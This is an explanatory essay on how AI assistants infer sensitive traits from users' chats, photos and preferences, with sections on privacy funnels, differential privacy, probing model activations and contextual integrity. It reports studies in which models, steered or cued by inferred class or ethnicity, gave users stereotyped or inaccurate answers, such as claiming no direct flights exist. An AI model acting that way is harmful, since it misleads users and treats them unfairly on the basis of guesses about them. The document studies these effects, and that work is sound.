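Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 people and used them to train RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, to predict the five main personality traits. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports accuracies of up to 60% for traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability. That number is hard to judge without knowing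 how many categories the model chose from, because guessing would score 50% with two equally common categories and 33% with three. The result is modest in either case, and it is consistent with the moderate correlations that researchers found on social media a decade earlier.

Larger models do not need the training step. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) used half a page of instructions telling the model to summarise the speaker's tone, pick out cues to each trait, justify its judgement in a few sentences and score each trait from 1 to 5. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, seven commercial models read people's streams of thought and transcripts of their daily video diaries, and the models' scores converged with the people's own questionnaires. According to the University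 of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the models predicted personality as well as or better than family and friends did.

The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the diary and the questionnaire both record how a person sees herself, while her friends judge what she does. A friend who sees her more clearly than she sees herself would score worse on this test. The test is still relevant to privacy, since how a user sees herself is close to what she might want to keep from an assistant. The material in these experiments was also unusually revealing, because people asked to speak freely about their thoughts say more about their character than people asking for help with a spreadsheet.

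A chatbot can steer an ordinary conversation towards answers that reveal personality. The system in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) asks about one trait at a time, starting with a prepared question and following up once if the answer is vague. Its instructions describe the tone as like talking with a friend over coffee.

Conversations about mental health reveal the most. In the most extreme case that *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes, including demographic, economic and clinical ones, from a single conversation in which no one had tried to draw the user out. This case is not evidence about the typical user, but it shows that one frank conversation can be enough to infer most of these attributes. It also supports what Staab and colleagues found with their anonymising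 tool, that a text still reveals much about its author after names and other identifiers are removed.

### Photographs

In April 2025, people began uploading photographs of dim bars and random street corners to ChatGPT and asking where they were taken. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, cite press reports that OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini identified the places quickly and often correctly. As with the Target story, successes spread more easily than failures, so the viral trend doesn't show how often the models were wrong. But the models can clearly do this, and it affects people other than the user. Someone who sends a photograph of friends at a bar may disclose where all of them were. Mireshghallah and Li found that 5.8% of the published research they surveyed dealt with this sort of indirect inference of personal attributes.

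An inference about a place can be checked against the record, but claims to read inner traits from faces are much more doubtful. In 2017 Kosinski and Yilun Wang reported that AI could infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and two large American gay rights organisations called the study "junk science". Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, question what the algorithm had detected. A picture chosen for a profile shows hairstyle, make-up, glasses and pose as well as the face. If the algorithm relies on styling, it may work on dating profiles and fail on passport photographs. That would refute any claim about faces, but the sexual orientation of people with dating profiles could still be inferred from their pictures.

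### People who did not disclose

The studies share a limitation because researchers can test predictions only on people whose true attributes they know, and most of those people had disclosed the attribute somewhere. The gay men in the study of Likes had stated on Facebook that they were interested only in men, and the women on Target's registry had announced their pregnancies. But the people with most to lose from an inference are those who have told nobody, and they may behave differently because they are hiding something. A man who conceals his orientation may also avoid the pages that openly gay men like. The ten men in the MIT study come closest to a test on undisclosed cases, but even they had told someone, or the students would not have known.

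Self-reported labels cause further errors. Someone who leaves a field blank, jokes in his profile or lies about drugs in a survey gives the researchers a wrong answer to check against. This usually makes a method look less accurate than it is. But if the same habit shapes both the label and the behaviour, the method may only be detecting who is willing to be open online.

The samples are narrow as well. The 2013 volunteers were Americans with an average age of about 26 who had chosen to use a personality app, and Jernigan and Mistree studied one university. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 Reddit forums likely to contain personal information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) widens the range with 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, countries that earlier work had mostly ignored. Although it studies health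 privacy, its survey recorded only the donors' age, gender and country. For health, as for most sensitive attributes, researchers rarely have an independent answer to compare with the model's guess.

Correlations also change over time. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, worked well for several winters and then overstated the number of cases by almost a factor of two. Harford reports that alarming news may have led healthy people to search for flu symptoms, or that Google may have changed the searches itself by suggesting diagnoses to people who typed in their symptoms. An assistant runs the same risk of influencing what it measures when it recommends something and then treats the user's acceptance as evidence about her.

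Better experiments would include a control for what a model can guess without the evidence. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which studies guesses made from an assistant's replies, has a model guess once from replies written with the sensitive information in memory and once from replies written without it. Subtracting the second success rate from the first shows how much the evidence improved the guesses. Without this control, a model that answers "probably not diabetic" for everybody will seem well informed, because most people don't have diabetes.

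## Can an assistant learn a preference without learning the sensitive fact behind it?

A rule such as Claude's default ban on storing information about health or religion limits only what an assistant writes down. If enough of a user's ordinary preferences correlate with a sensitive attribute, the assistant's notes still reveal that attribute, even though no entry names it.

### Three preferences and a pregnancy

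In this hypothetical example, an assistant has 10,000 users, 2% of whom are pregnant, and it is not allowed to record pregnancy. Over a few weeks, it learns three of one user's preferences, each more common among pregnant users than among others.

| What the assistant has learned | Share of pregnant users | Share of other users | Pregnant users who fit so far | Other users who fit so far | Probability of pregnancy |
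|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Avoids alcohol | 95% | 20% | 190 | 1,960 | 9% |
| Wants unscented products | 60% | 15% | 114 | 294 | 28% |
| Likes loose clothing | 70% | 10% | 80 | 29 | 73% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Each preference multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two percentages, which is 4.75 for alcohol, 4 for unscented products and 7 for clothing. Multiplied together, these ratios come to 133, so the final odds are 133 to 49, a probability of 73%.

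None of the preferences reveals much alone. The preference for loose clothing is the most informative, and by itself it would raise the probability only to 12.5%. Deleting that preference afterwards would still leave the probability at 28%, fourteen times the average.

The multiplication is only correct if the three preferences are independent both among pregnant users and among the rest, and they may well not be. People with eczema, for instance, might want both unscented products and loose clothes. Suppose that 40% of the 294 other users who fit after two preferences like loose clothing, rather than 10%. The final probability of pregnancy is then 40% instead of 73%, but the notes reveal less about pregnancy only because they now also suggest a skin disease.

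A language model that reads the three notes about drinks, soap and clothes before answering can infer that the user is pregnant, and so can a person who sees them. When the user looks through her list, though, she finds no entry on pregnancy to delete.

Changes in behaviour can be proxies too. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe a Mr. T, who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops. An analyst might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that he has type 2 diabetes, even though few people would list bread as a sensitive subject.

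### The privacy funnel

The trade-off has a standard mathematical form. Let Y be the user's preferences, S the sensitive attribute, and Z the version of Y that the assistant stores, perhaps after blurring or dropping some of it. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, look for the Z that does the following:

minimise I(S; Z) subject to I(Y; Z) ≥ R

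The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. R is how much the assistant needs to know about the preferences to be useful. In this setting, the recipient of Z provides the service the user wants but might also pry, and a company that runs an assistant is in the same position.

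An assistant can learn a preference without learning the sensitive fact behind it when part of the preference is unrelated to that fact. For example, if the preference consists of a user's favourite cuisine and whether they drink, and cuisine is unrelated to pregnancy, the assistant can store the cuisine alone. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls this perfect privacy, meaning that the stored data contains some information about the preference and none about the sensitive fact. It is generally possible only if the preference has more than two possible values.

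With two values, there is no harmless part to keep. In the invented example, 8.8% of the users who avoid alcohol are pregnant, against 0.1% of those who drink. If a stored note implies that a user avoids alcohol with probability q, her probability of pregnancy is

0.1% + q × 8.7%

The note can leave this figure unchanged only if it leaves q unchanged, in which case it is useless for choosing a restaurant.

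As a compromise, the assistant could randomly store the wrong answer a quarter of the time. A note reading "avoids alcohol" would then imply a 4% chance of pregnancy instead of 9%. Three such notes together would imply a 12.5% chance instead of 73%, but all three would be correct for only 42% of users.

The leak, I(S; Z), is also at least R − H(Y | S), where H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the preference that remains once the attribute is known. If the attribute fully determines the preference, H(Y | S) is zero, and each bit the assistant stores about the preference is a bit about the attribute. A traveller who needs a hotel near a dialysis centre is close to this extreme. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) uses the term "privacy region" for the graph of the smallest possible leak for each amount of useful information, and constructs examples that lie on its upper and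 lower bounds.

Makhdoumi and colleagues look for a good Z with a program that starts by storing Y exactly. At each step, the program merges the two values of Y whose merger removes the most information about S, and it continues as long as I(Y; Z) stays at or above R. An assistant might merge "alcohol-free beer" and "lager" into "beer". Choosing the best merger at each step does not always produce the best Z overall.

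They also prove that a small I(S; Z) limits what any observer can gain on average, for any use of the information, as long as the loss from a wrong guess has an upper limit. So a designer doesn't need to predict whether the observer will be an insurer or a relative.

The funnel limits leakage only on average, so it can still reveal a lot about a few users. Because pregnancy is rare in the example, the total uncertainty about it is just 0.14 bits per user. The three preferences together reveal only about 0.07 bits, but for the roughly 1% of users who have all three, the probability of pregnancy rises from 2% to 73%. Whoever builds the funnel must also choose S in advance and know how it correlates with the preferences, so hiding pregnancy requires data on who is pregnant.

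### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the best-known mathematical definition of privacy, and it protects something different. It applies to a procedure K that uses some randomness to compute results from a database. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the condition as

Pr[K(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ T]

for every set T of possible results and every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's row. The number ε ("epsilon") sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, no result is more than 11% likelier with a person's data than without them, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether she took part or what her row contained. At ε = 8, a result may be almost 3,000 times likelier. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, report that early theoretical work suggested values such as 0.1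 or 0.01, while practitioners now prefer 1 to 8 for the sake of accuracy. A procedure usually meets the condition by adding random noise to its results, and the guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows.

Dwork illustrates a limit of differential privacy with a story about Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen even if her data had been left out of the study. Differential privacy ensures that Mary suffers no significant harm from taking part, but it does not protect her from the study's conclusions, which may also help her, for instance by persuading her to quit smoking.

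Dwork and Roth accept that people know more about the smoker after the study, but do not count this as a leak of his information. Researchers have good reason not to use a stricter definition, under which someone loses privacy whenever a publication changes what an observer believes about them. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that "smoking causes cancer" would itself be a violation under such a definition.

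The question became a public dispute over the 2020 United States census. Kenny and colleagues used census statistics to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate when the statistics came from a differentially private system, so they concluded that the system might not protect everyone's privacy. Ten experts replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) that calling such a prediction a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack". They argued that the prediction depends on a pattern in the population and changes if the voter moves house, so it reveals nothing about her own census form.

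They are right about the census form, but a voter whose ethnicity a stranger has correctly guessed may not care which records the guess came from. Protecting a person's record is a separate aim from protecting her from conclusions others draw about her, and an assistant's inferences mostly threaten the second. For example, a company could use a very small ε to estimate the percentages in the pregnancy table from a million customers' purchases without exposing any of them, and then apply the table to its next user.

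Noise can also be added to the notes about a single user. Benthall and Cummings describe a "local" form of differential privacy in which people randomise their data before handing them over. The notes that are wrong a quarter of the time meet this definition, with ε = 1.1 for each note. The noise weakens conclusions about the user, but it blurs harmless preferences as much as revealing ones. As ε approaches zero, every user's notes look alike, and the assistant can no longer personalise anything.

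### Removing an attribute from a representation

The notes in these examples are short sentences, but many systems instead turn a text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and base their decisions on it. Researchers have tried to train systems whose representations leave out the author's sex, age or ethnicity.

A common method is adversarial training. An encoder produces the representation. A second part of the system uses it for the intended task, and a third, the adversary, is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from it. Training rewards the encoder when the task succeeds and the adversary fails.

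Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text encoders against an adversary that tried to predict a demographic attribute, until the adversary did no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the same representations. The new classifier recovered the attribute with substantially better accuracy than chance across several tasks, attributes and datasets. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary without removing the attribute from its representations.

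Later methods do better. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that its system protected attributes better than earlier ones on eight datasets and could remove several attributes at once. It includes a proof that, under certain conditions, training ends with no leak. In a plot of the representations of short biographies, men and women form clearly separate groups before training and are hard to tell apart afterwards. A two-dimensional plot can miss remaining differences, though, and the proof applies only where its conditions hold. No method can avoid the limit from the funnel. If the task is to predict something correlated with sex, a representation that is good for the task must contain some information about sex.

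### Attributes inside a language model

A modern assistant also has a representation of the user that nobody designed. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to produce the next word. If the activations encode the user's age or class, that attribute can affect an answer without appearing in the assistant's notes.

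Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such attributes in the activations of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played a given role, such as an older adult or someone of low social class. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to predict each attribute. On conversations not used in training, the probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for class.

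The researchers also changed the activations to test whether this changed the answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed the activations towards low social class, it answered that there were no direct flights. GPT-4 compared answers produced under opposite settings and correctly identified which was which for at least 93% of the test questions.

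When 19 people chatted with the system and saw its guesses on a dashboard, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. But a program that guessed "adult woman with a degree" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women. The participants' experiments with the controls are more informative. When one participant who was planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives set the class indicator to low, the model shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set the gender to male.

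Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, casts doubt on the high probe scores. He trained a plain classifier on the words of the same conversations, without looking inside the model, and it scored 92% to 98%, about as well as the probes. The role-played users had mentioned so many revealing details that counting words was enough. The scores therefore neither prove nor disprove that the model has an internal picture of the user, but the changed flights and itineraries still show that the activations can affect what people are told.

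*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that probes on a small Llama model could tell writing styles associated with women from those associated with men 98.8% of the time, but could tell the gender of the name at the end of a message only 71.7% of the time. The first result is open to a similar doubt, because style is present in the words and a word counter might also tell the styles apart well.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided much of this problem. They trained their probes only on introductions in which users either stated a demographic group or gave no such information. They then tested the probes on conversations in which users never mentioned a group but asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically linked to one, such as miso soup. A word counter trained on the introductions could not connect miso soup with an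 ethnic group. In Google's Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Asking the models directly did not expose this, as at most 2% of the answers named the stereotyped group when the simulated user asked "What is my race?" But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about attending a festival of "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

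The team also tried to correct the models by shifting their activations. This worked well for restoring a group the user had stated. Shifting them towards "no information" worked poorly, and answers to indirect requests, such as the one for a story, then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

### When answers follow the cues

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) linked changes in a model's activations to changes in its recommendations. They wrote matched pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at an identity, such as by mentioning Kwanzaa, and ended each by asking for five films. Across five models, hints that the user was Black or a child always changed the recommendations, while hints that the user was white never did. The more the hints changed the activations in certain layers, the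 more the films tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

They then removed the component of the activations linked to one attribute. In Mistral, removing gender cut the share of films with stereotyped gender associations by 17 percentage points and left racial associations almost unchanged. This was one of the best results, as only seven of 18 attempts significantly reduced the targeted content, and only three of those left the other attribute alone. Telling the models to ignore demographics usually did less, and sometimes increased the stereotyping. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of identity from the effect of topic, because a model might recommend certain films after a mention of Kwanzaa without representing anyone's race.

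In real conversations, topic seems to matter a great deal to what a model can infer about a user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 conversations from people who had reported attributes such as their age, gender and religion. Kimi K2.6, a strong model, tried to identify seven such attributes from a single conversation. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Its accuracy was far below GPT-4's on the hand-picked Reddit labels.

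The researchers then added questions about topics such as salary to the end of each conversation. The average salary that a model told people to ask for differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, but the figures differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The best predictor was the conversation's topic. People got higher figures after discussing luxury travel and lower ones after discussing a job search. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why their figures were slightly lower on average.

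A model can therefore treat groups differently without having inferred anyone's group. The differences here were small, but each answer followed only one conversation, and many participants had not chosen their own subject. An assistant with months of one person's messages has much more information about them. Instructing the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

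### What a ban on named attributes can do

Forbidding an assistant to write "pregnant" has some value because it keeps the assistant from showing the word on a shared screen, exporting it to another company or storing a 73% probability of pregnancy as a fact. But the assistant could still recommend baby clothes to a user who avoids alcohol and wants unscented soap.

Banning the proxies as well would be hard to do sensibly. The list would have to include preferences about soap, clothing and bread, and most people who have these preferences aren't hiding anything sensitive. A woman who avoids alcohol would have to tell her assistant so before every dinner. Some people with the sensitive attribute, such as the traveller on dialysis, would be among those who lose most, because their preferences are often the most closely tied to it.

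A rule could instead limit how far the whole user model may shift the probability of a sensitive attribute from its base rate. In the example, a limit of 10% would let the assistant keep the note about alcohol but not all three preferences. Elazar and Goldberg's result suggests that testing for compliance would require a newly trained classifier, not the one that the system had learned to defeat. The test would also require someone to make the inference that the rule is meant to prevent. A company could run it before release on volunteers who had disclosed the attribute, without calculating a pregnancy score for every user, but it would learn less from them about users who have told nobody.

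## What does contextual integrity say about inferred information?

*Contextual integrity* is a theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the legitimate norms of its social context. Under this theory, the same diagnosis can pass properly from a patient to her doctor but improperly from the doctor to the patient's employer. The theory has no list of facts to protect, whereas a ban on named attributes starts from such a list, which might include pregnancy or religion.

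### Appropriate flow and its five parameters

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, restates the theory she introduced to legal scholars in 2004. She uses "flow" as a neutral word for information passing from one party to another. Tenants who tell landlords about their finances and taxpayers who report their earnings give up no privacy, because these flows are appropriate. In her view, people who talk of trading privacy for security or convenience are assuming that privacy means secrecy.

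A flow of information is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social context, such as health care, education, politics or family life. Each context has its own roles, activities and purposes. People may dispute the purposes, for example whether medicine should put prevention before cure. Some norms are laws, and others are unwritten customs, such as not asking colleagues what they earn.

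Stating such a norm fully requires five parameters: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information may pass. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, gives the example of a mortgage application. A credit bureau sends the bank a credit report about the applicant, and the transmission principle is that the applicant has signed a waiver. Other transmission principles include confidentiality, legal requirement, sale and reciprocity.

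Changing one parameter can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Passers-by have always been able to see who is on the street, but the people they see can look back. A street camera removes that reciprocity, so the fact that everyone there was already "in public" is not enough to justify the camera. Consent is one transmission principle among many, which is why Nissenbaum rejects the common definition of privacy as control over information about oneself.

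A new practice that breaks an established norm is suspect, but it may still be justified. Nissenbaum would compare it with the old practice in three respects: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the context. Her attention to the purposes of the context sets her theory apart from most others. If patients fear that their records will reach the wrong people, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, and an untreated illness can spread. Medical confidentiality therefore protects other people as well as the patient. The same purposes can also count against a patient's wishes, for instance when doctors pass information to public health officials to contain a disease.

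### The data food chain

Nissenbaum describes inference as movement up a food chain, in which "higher-order" data feed on "lower-order" data. In an example she takes from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, a priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he heard had committed a murder. Another guest greets the priest and mentions being the first person to confess to him. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that the guest committed a murder, though neither remark reveals this alone.

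Higher-order data may fall under familiar concepts, such as heart disease, or invented labels, such as "rural everlasting", a data brokers' category for older, less educated rural people with low net worth. Nissenbaum sees little difference between the two for privacy, because both are used to sort people for different treatment. Her point applies to assistants that write their own labels. A General User Model can describe a user as "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", which is on no list of sensitive attributes but might interest an employer.

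She then sets out the "prevailing logic" that lets companies use whatever they can infer. It has three premises:

1. A company that provides a service is entitled to the data its users generate, on terms that the company writes into its own privacy policy.
2. Those data are property. Companies may buy, sell and share them, or acquire them by taking over the firm that holds them, with little regard for their content or origin.
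3. A company that lawfully holds data and infers something new from them has not compromised anyone's privacy.

Defenders of the third premise, which the next section examines, appeal to free speech and to the right to think and reason. If all three premises hold, the rules for the raw data also govern everything inferred from that data. For example, a medical insurer that acquired a fitness-tracking company's records could handle its predictions about customers' heart health under the same loose rules as their step counts.

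Nissenbaum replies that the norms for information about heart disease apply however someone obtains it. People accept that a fitness app receives their weight and habits, but they expect a clinic's diagnosis to stay under medical confidentiality. Learning that heart disease can be inferred from step counts does not change that expectation. The insurer's ability to infer the disease does not entitle it to know. Similarly, if the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when he posts it, an accurate prediction from his friendships does not lift the restriction.

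She also suggests the reverse, that a shop might have to handle information about purchases of toiletries and vitamins under the rules for pregnancy, rather than handle an inferred pregnancy under the rules for toiletries and vitamins. She defends this idea by pointing out that similar changes have won broad support. The United States restricted the flow of Social Security numbers once their role in identity fraud became clear, and after Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 many people demanded limits on government access to records of who had called whom. She also draws a comparison with fertiliser, a harmless product that terrorists have used to make bombs. In 2011 the American government proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate to register.

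Nissenbaum holds that someone has to evaluate each flow, and that the logic or statistics behind an inference cannot replace that evaluation. She does not claim that data always takes on the stricter norm of what can be inferred from it. This caution is necessary because if every proxy inherited the strictest norm of anything it might reveal, a preference for unscented soap would fall under medical confidentiality. The fertiliser rule is milder, since it leaves small purchases alone. The counterpart for an assistant would be to restrict combinations of preferences that together point strongly to a sensitive attribute, while leaving each preference usable by itself.

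### Clicks and sensor readings

Nissenbaum admits that the theory has a difficulty at the bottom of the chain. People's norms are about things they understand, such as a doctor, an address or a heroin overdose. But a mouse click reaches a computer as an electrical pulse, and a phone reports its position as coordinates. She calls such records *data primitives* and compares them to a dent in wet sand. An observer may recognise the dent as a footprint, perhaps an escaped prisoner's, but until then it has no meaning and no norm applies to it.

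Engineers who want to design for privacy run into the problem of inferred information early. Temperature, light and motion readings can reveal where people are in a building, but one manufacturer of "smart" lighting and heating controls was convinced that privacy had no place in the design because its system recorded only those readings. Researchers have also used phone sensor data to predict whether the owner is impulsive.

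Asking users for permission is a poor solution, since they cannot meaningfully agree to the collection of something they don't understand. Nissenbaum argues that rival theorists who define privacy as secrecy or control face the same problem. They do not defend an absolute right over all data, so they too must explain why some data deserve protection, which requires saying what the data mean.

She has no finished solution, but she proposes that companies let others inspect the steps by which they infer, for example, "home" from GPS traces. Companies would also answer for the results and bear the burden of proving that their inferences do no harm. Such harms include those to people whom a system classifies wrongly, like the 980 healthy users flagged in the earlier example. She and her colleagues were also working on rules based on where data comes from, for cases where the type of information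 is no longer a reliable guide.

Privacy norms are easier to apply to AI assistants in one respect, because much of what assistants observe is already in words. A General User Model even turns screenshots into sentences before it infers anything, so a norm can apply early on. But a language model can also act on information about the user that it never puts into words. When Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards low social class, it told the user that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. The system did not need to write a sentence about the user's class that a norm could have governed.

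### Hanna's rough night

Hanna mentioned a "rough night" when she asked her assistant to move a meeting. From this, the assistant could infer that she might have a sleep disorder. Suppose it later asks a hotel for a quiet room on medical grounds. The five parameters of that request are as follows.

| Parameter | Hanna's message | The inference | The request to the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hanna | Hanna | Hanna |
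| Sender | Hanna | Unclear | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant | The assistant, and perhaps the company that runs it | The hotel |
| Information type | A change of schedule and a remark about her night | A possible sleep disorder | A medical need for quiet |
| Transmission principle | To get the meeting moved | None that she set | None that she set |

It is hard to name the sender of an inferred fact because nobody sent it. If the assistant counts as the sender, it is also the recipient. A flow needs two parties, so on this reading there would be no flow to judge until the assistant told someone else.

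The Facebook example suggests a better reading. The wrong there is that the recipient obtained a fact that should have come only from the user, by his own choice. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, support this reading with the case of a doctor who can read minds. The doctor and patient keep their usual roles, but the doctor now acquires kinds of information that patients normally choose whether to share. Register and colleagues count this as a change in the flow of information, and they compare AI agents' powers of inference to the doctor's. Hanna's assistant has likewise obtained health information without the usual condition that she chooses to disclose it. The drawback of this reading is that it makes Hanna the "sender" of something she never sent.

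Adding a sixth parameter, the *use* of information, would remove the strain. Anupam Datta, who worked on a formal version of the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to add it. She writes that she is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can obtain data by acquiring another firm even where rules forbid the two to exchange it. With this parameter, one could ask directly whether a remark Hanna made to get a meeting moved may also be used to assess her health.

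It is also unclear who or what counts as the recipient. Register and colleagues distinguish *weak access*, in which a person or system acquires information, from *strong access*, in which someone perceives or understands it. They leave open whether software is capable of strong access, since that depends on whether strong access requires understanding or conscious experience. If software has only weak access and nobody else can read what it stores, an assistant might improve privacy, for example by offering therapy in which no person hears the patient's secrets. But weak access can still harm people, as when a program rejects a mortgage application because of a health inference that no human ever sees.

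The assistant therefore counts as a recipient, as any human reader would. The company that runs it may have access to the same store, and the hotel is a further recipient with a different role. Under the theory, each of them needs a separate judgement, because a norm that lets Hanna's assistant know about her nights does not cover her hotel.

Nissenbaum considered which context governs a technology with many uses before large language models made assistants so versatile. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that companies should use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers provided it. Businesses and others took "context" to mean the technology, the business model or the industry. Nissenbaum objects that if the technology sets the norms, anything it makes possible counts as proper, and if the business model sets them, users have agreed to whatever the company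 chooses to do. An industry's shared standards are a little better, but its dominant firms may write them. She argues that the context must be a social domain, such as health or family. A doctor who hears about a symptom by telephone, for example, owes the patient the same confidentiality as in person.

By this standard, neither using an assistant nor using email is a context. Buzz, Google's attempt to build a social network out of Gmail data, provoked outrage because people use one email account for many separate parts of their lives. Hanna's message belongs to two domains, since the meeting concerns work and the bad night concerns health or home. The assistant could follow work norms when it reschedules the meeting and health care norms when it handles any conclusion about her sleep.

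In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) doubts that existing norms are enough when a technology blurs the boundaries between domains. Social media mix friendship, work and public debate, so people no longer know which norms to apply. He thinks such technologies may need new norms, but that we should first ask whether we want them to blur the boundaries at all. The same question applies to an assistant with one memory for everything. Claude's separate memory for each project helps only if users sort their projects by domain.

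With the flow described, the three comparisons can begin. Hanna gains quieter hotels and later meetings from the inference, but risks an employer or insurer hearing of a disorder she may not have. She also cannot contest a conclusion she doesn't know about, which is hardly fair to her. As for purposes, users who expect medical conclusions from passing remarks may stop making such remarks, as worried patients keep things from their doctors, and the assistant would then serve them less well. On balance, it seems acceptable for the assistant to suggest an afternoon slot, but not to store a possible sleep disorder for later tasks or mention one to a hotel. Someone who cares more about convenience could go through the same steps and allow all three.

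### Who decides what the context is?

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, worries mainly about such disagreement. He imagines a neutral judge who has to apply the theory in a dispute between a company and a user. The judge must weigh values that include freedom, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth, with no order of importance among them. The two sides will also describe the context differently. Supporters of the theory have compared Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' records confidential, whereas Google would describe a business with customers and advertisers. The library comparison could also be used against the user. Diamantis had to show his driving licence to get a card at his local library, so a clever lawyer could argue that Google may demand identification before each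 search.

Diamantis expects vague standards to favour whoever can afford the better lawyers. The maker of Hanna's assistant could say that she had signed up for a personalised service, whose purpose is to infer what she needs. Diamantis concedes that every rival theory may be worse, and that American law, which mostly relies on notice and consent, already leaves companies nearly unrestricted. He suggests that supporters of contextual integrity could reduce the danger by always describing the context from one party's viewpoint. If that party were the person the information is about, the context of Hanna's message would be the one she had in mind, getting a meeting moved.

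### Old customs and new technology

Several critics object that the theory favours existing custom. Nissenbaum agrees that her presumption is "conservative", but defends it by arguing that an established norm usually represents a settled compromise between many interests. She allows that this may be naive, since some customs survive because they suit the powerful, and hopes that the three comparisons will expose those. Van de Poel answers that the comparisons are made only when a technology breaks a norm, so they miss technologies that deepen an existing injustice without breaking one.

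The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill defends a version of "Chesterton's fence", the advice not to remove a fence without knowing why it is there. Van de Poel has some sympathy with this, but points out that when a problem is new, as climate change was, keeping the old norms too long can be the greater danger.

Diamantis objects that companies can shift customs. A company that changes its practices in small steps never departs far from what people are used to, and each step becomes the baseline for the next. ChatGPT's memory shows how this could happen. It grew in yearly steps from individual notes to a picture of the user built from many past conversations. The 2026 version is a modest change from the year before, but a very large one from a chatbot that forgot everything. Nissenbaum can reply that her test applies to established norms as well as new practices, but Diamantis notes that people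 rarely bring a complaint about something they have come to regard as normal.

The opposite complaint is that new technology has no customs for the theory to favour. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that evaluators then borrow norms from a different context, as when they compare web search to libraries. Under the theory, a norm is legitimate because a particular context shaped it over time, so it loses that justification when someone applies it elsewhere. Prégent adds that choosing which norm should prevail is subjective. She concludes that the theory can assess the most disruptive technologies only in retrospect.

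Nissenbaum had already conceded that the relevant norms may be impossible to find. She wrote that the flow can then be described with the five parameters and evaluated directly against interests, values and purposes, without comparing it to an older practice. This answers the objection that the theory borrows from older practices, but the evaluation then depends entirely on the part of the theory that Diamantis finds least determinate.

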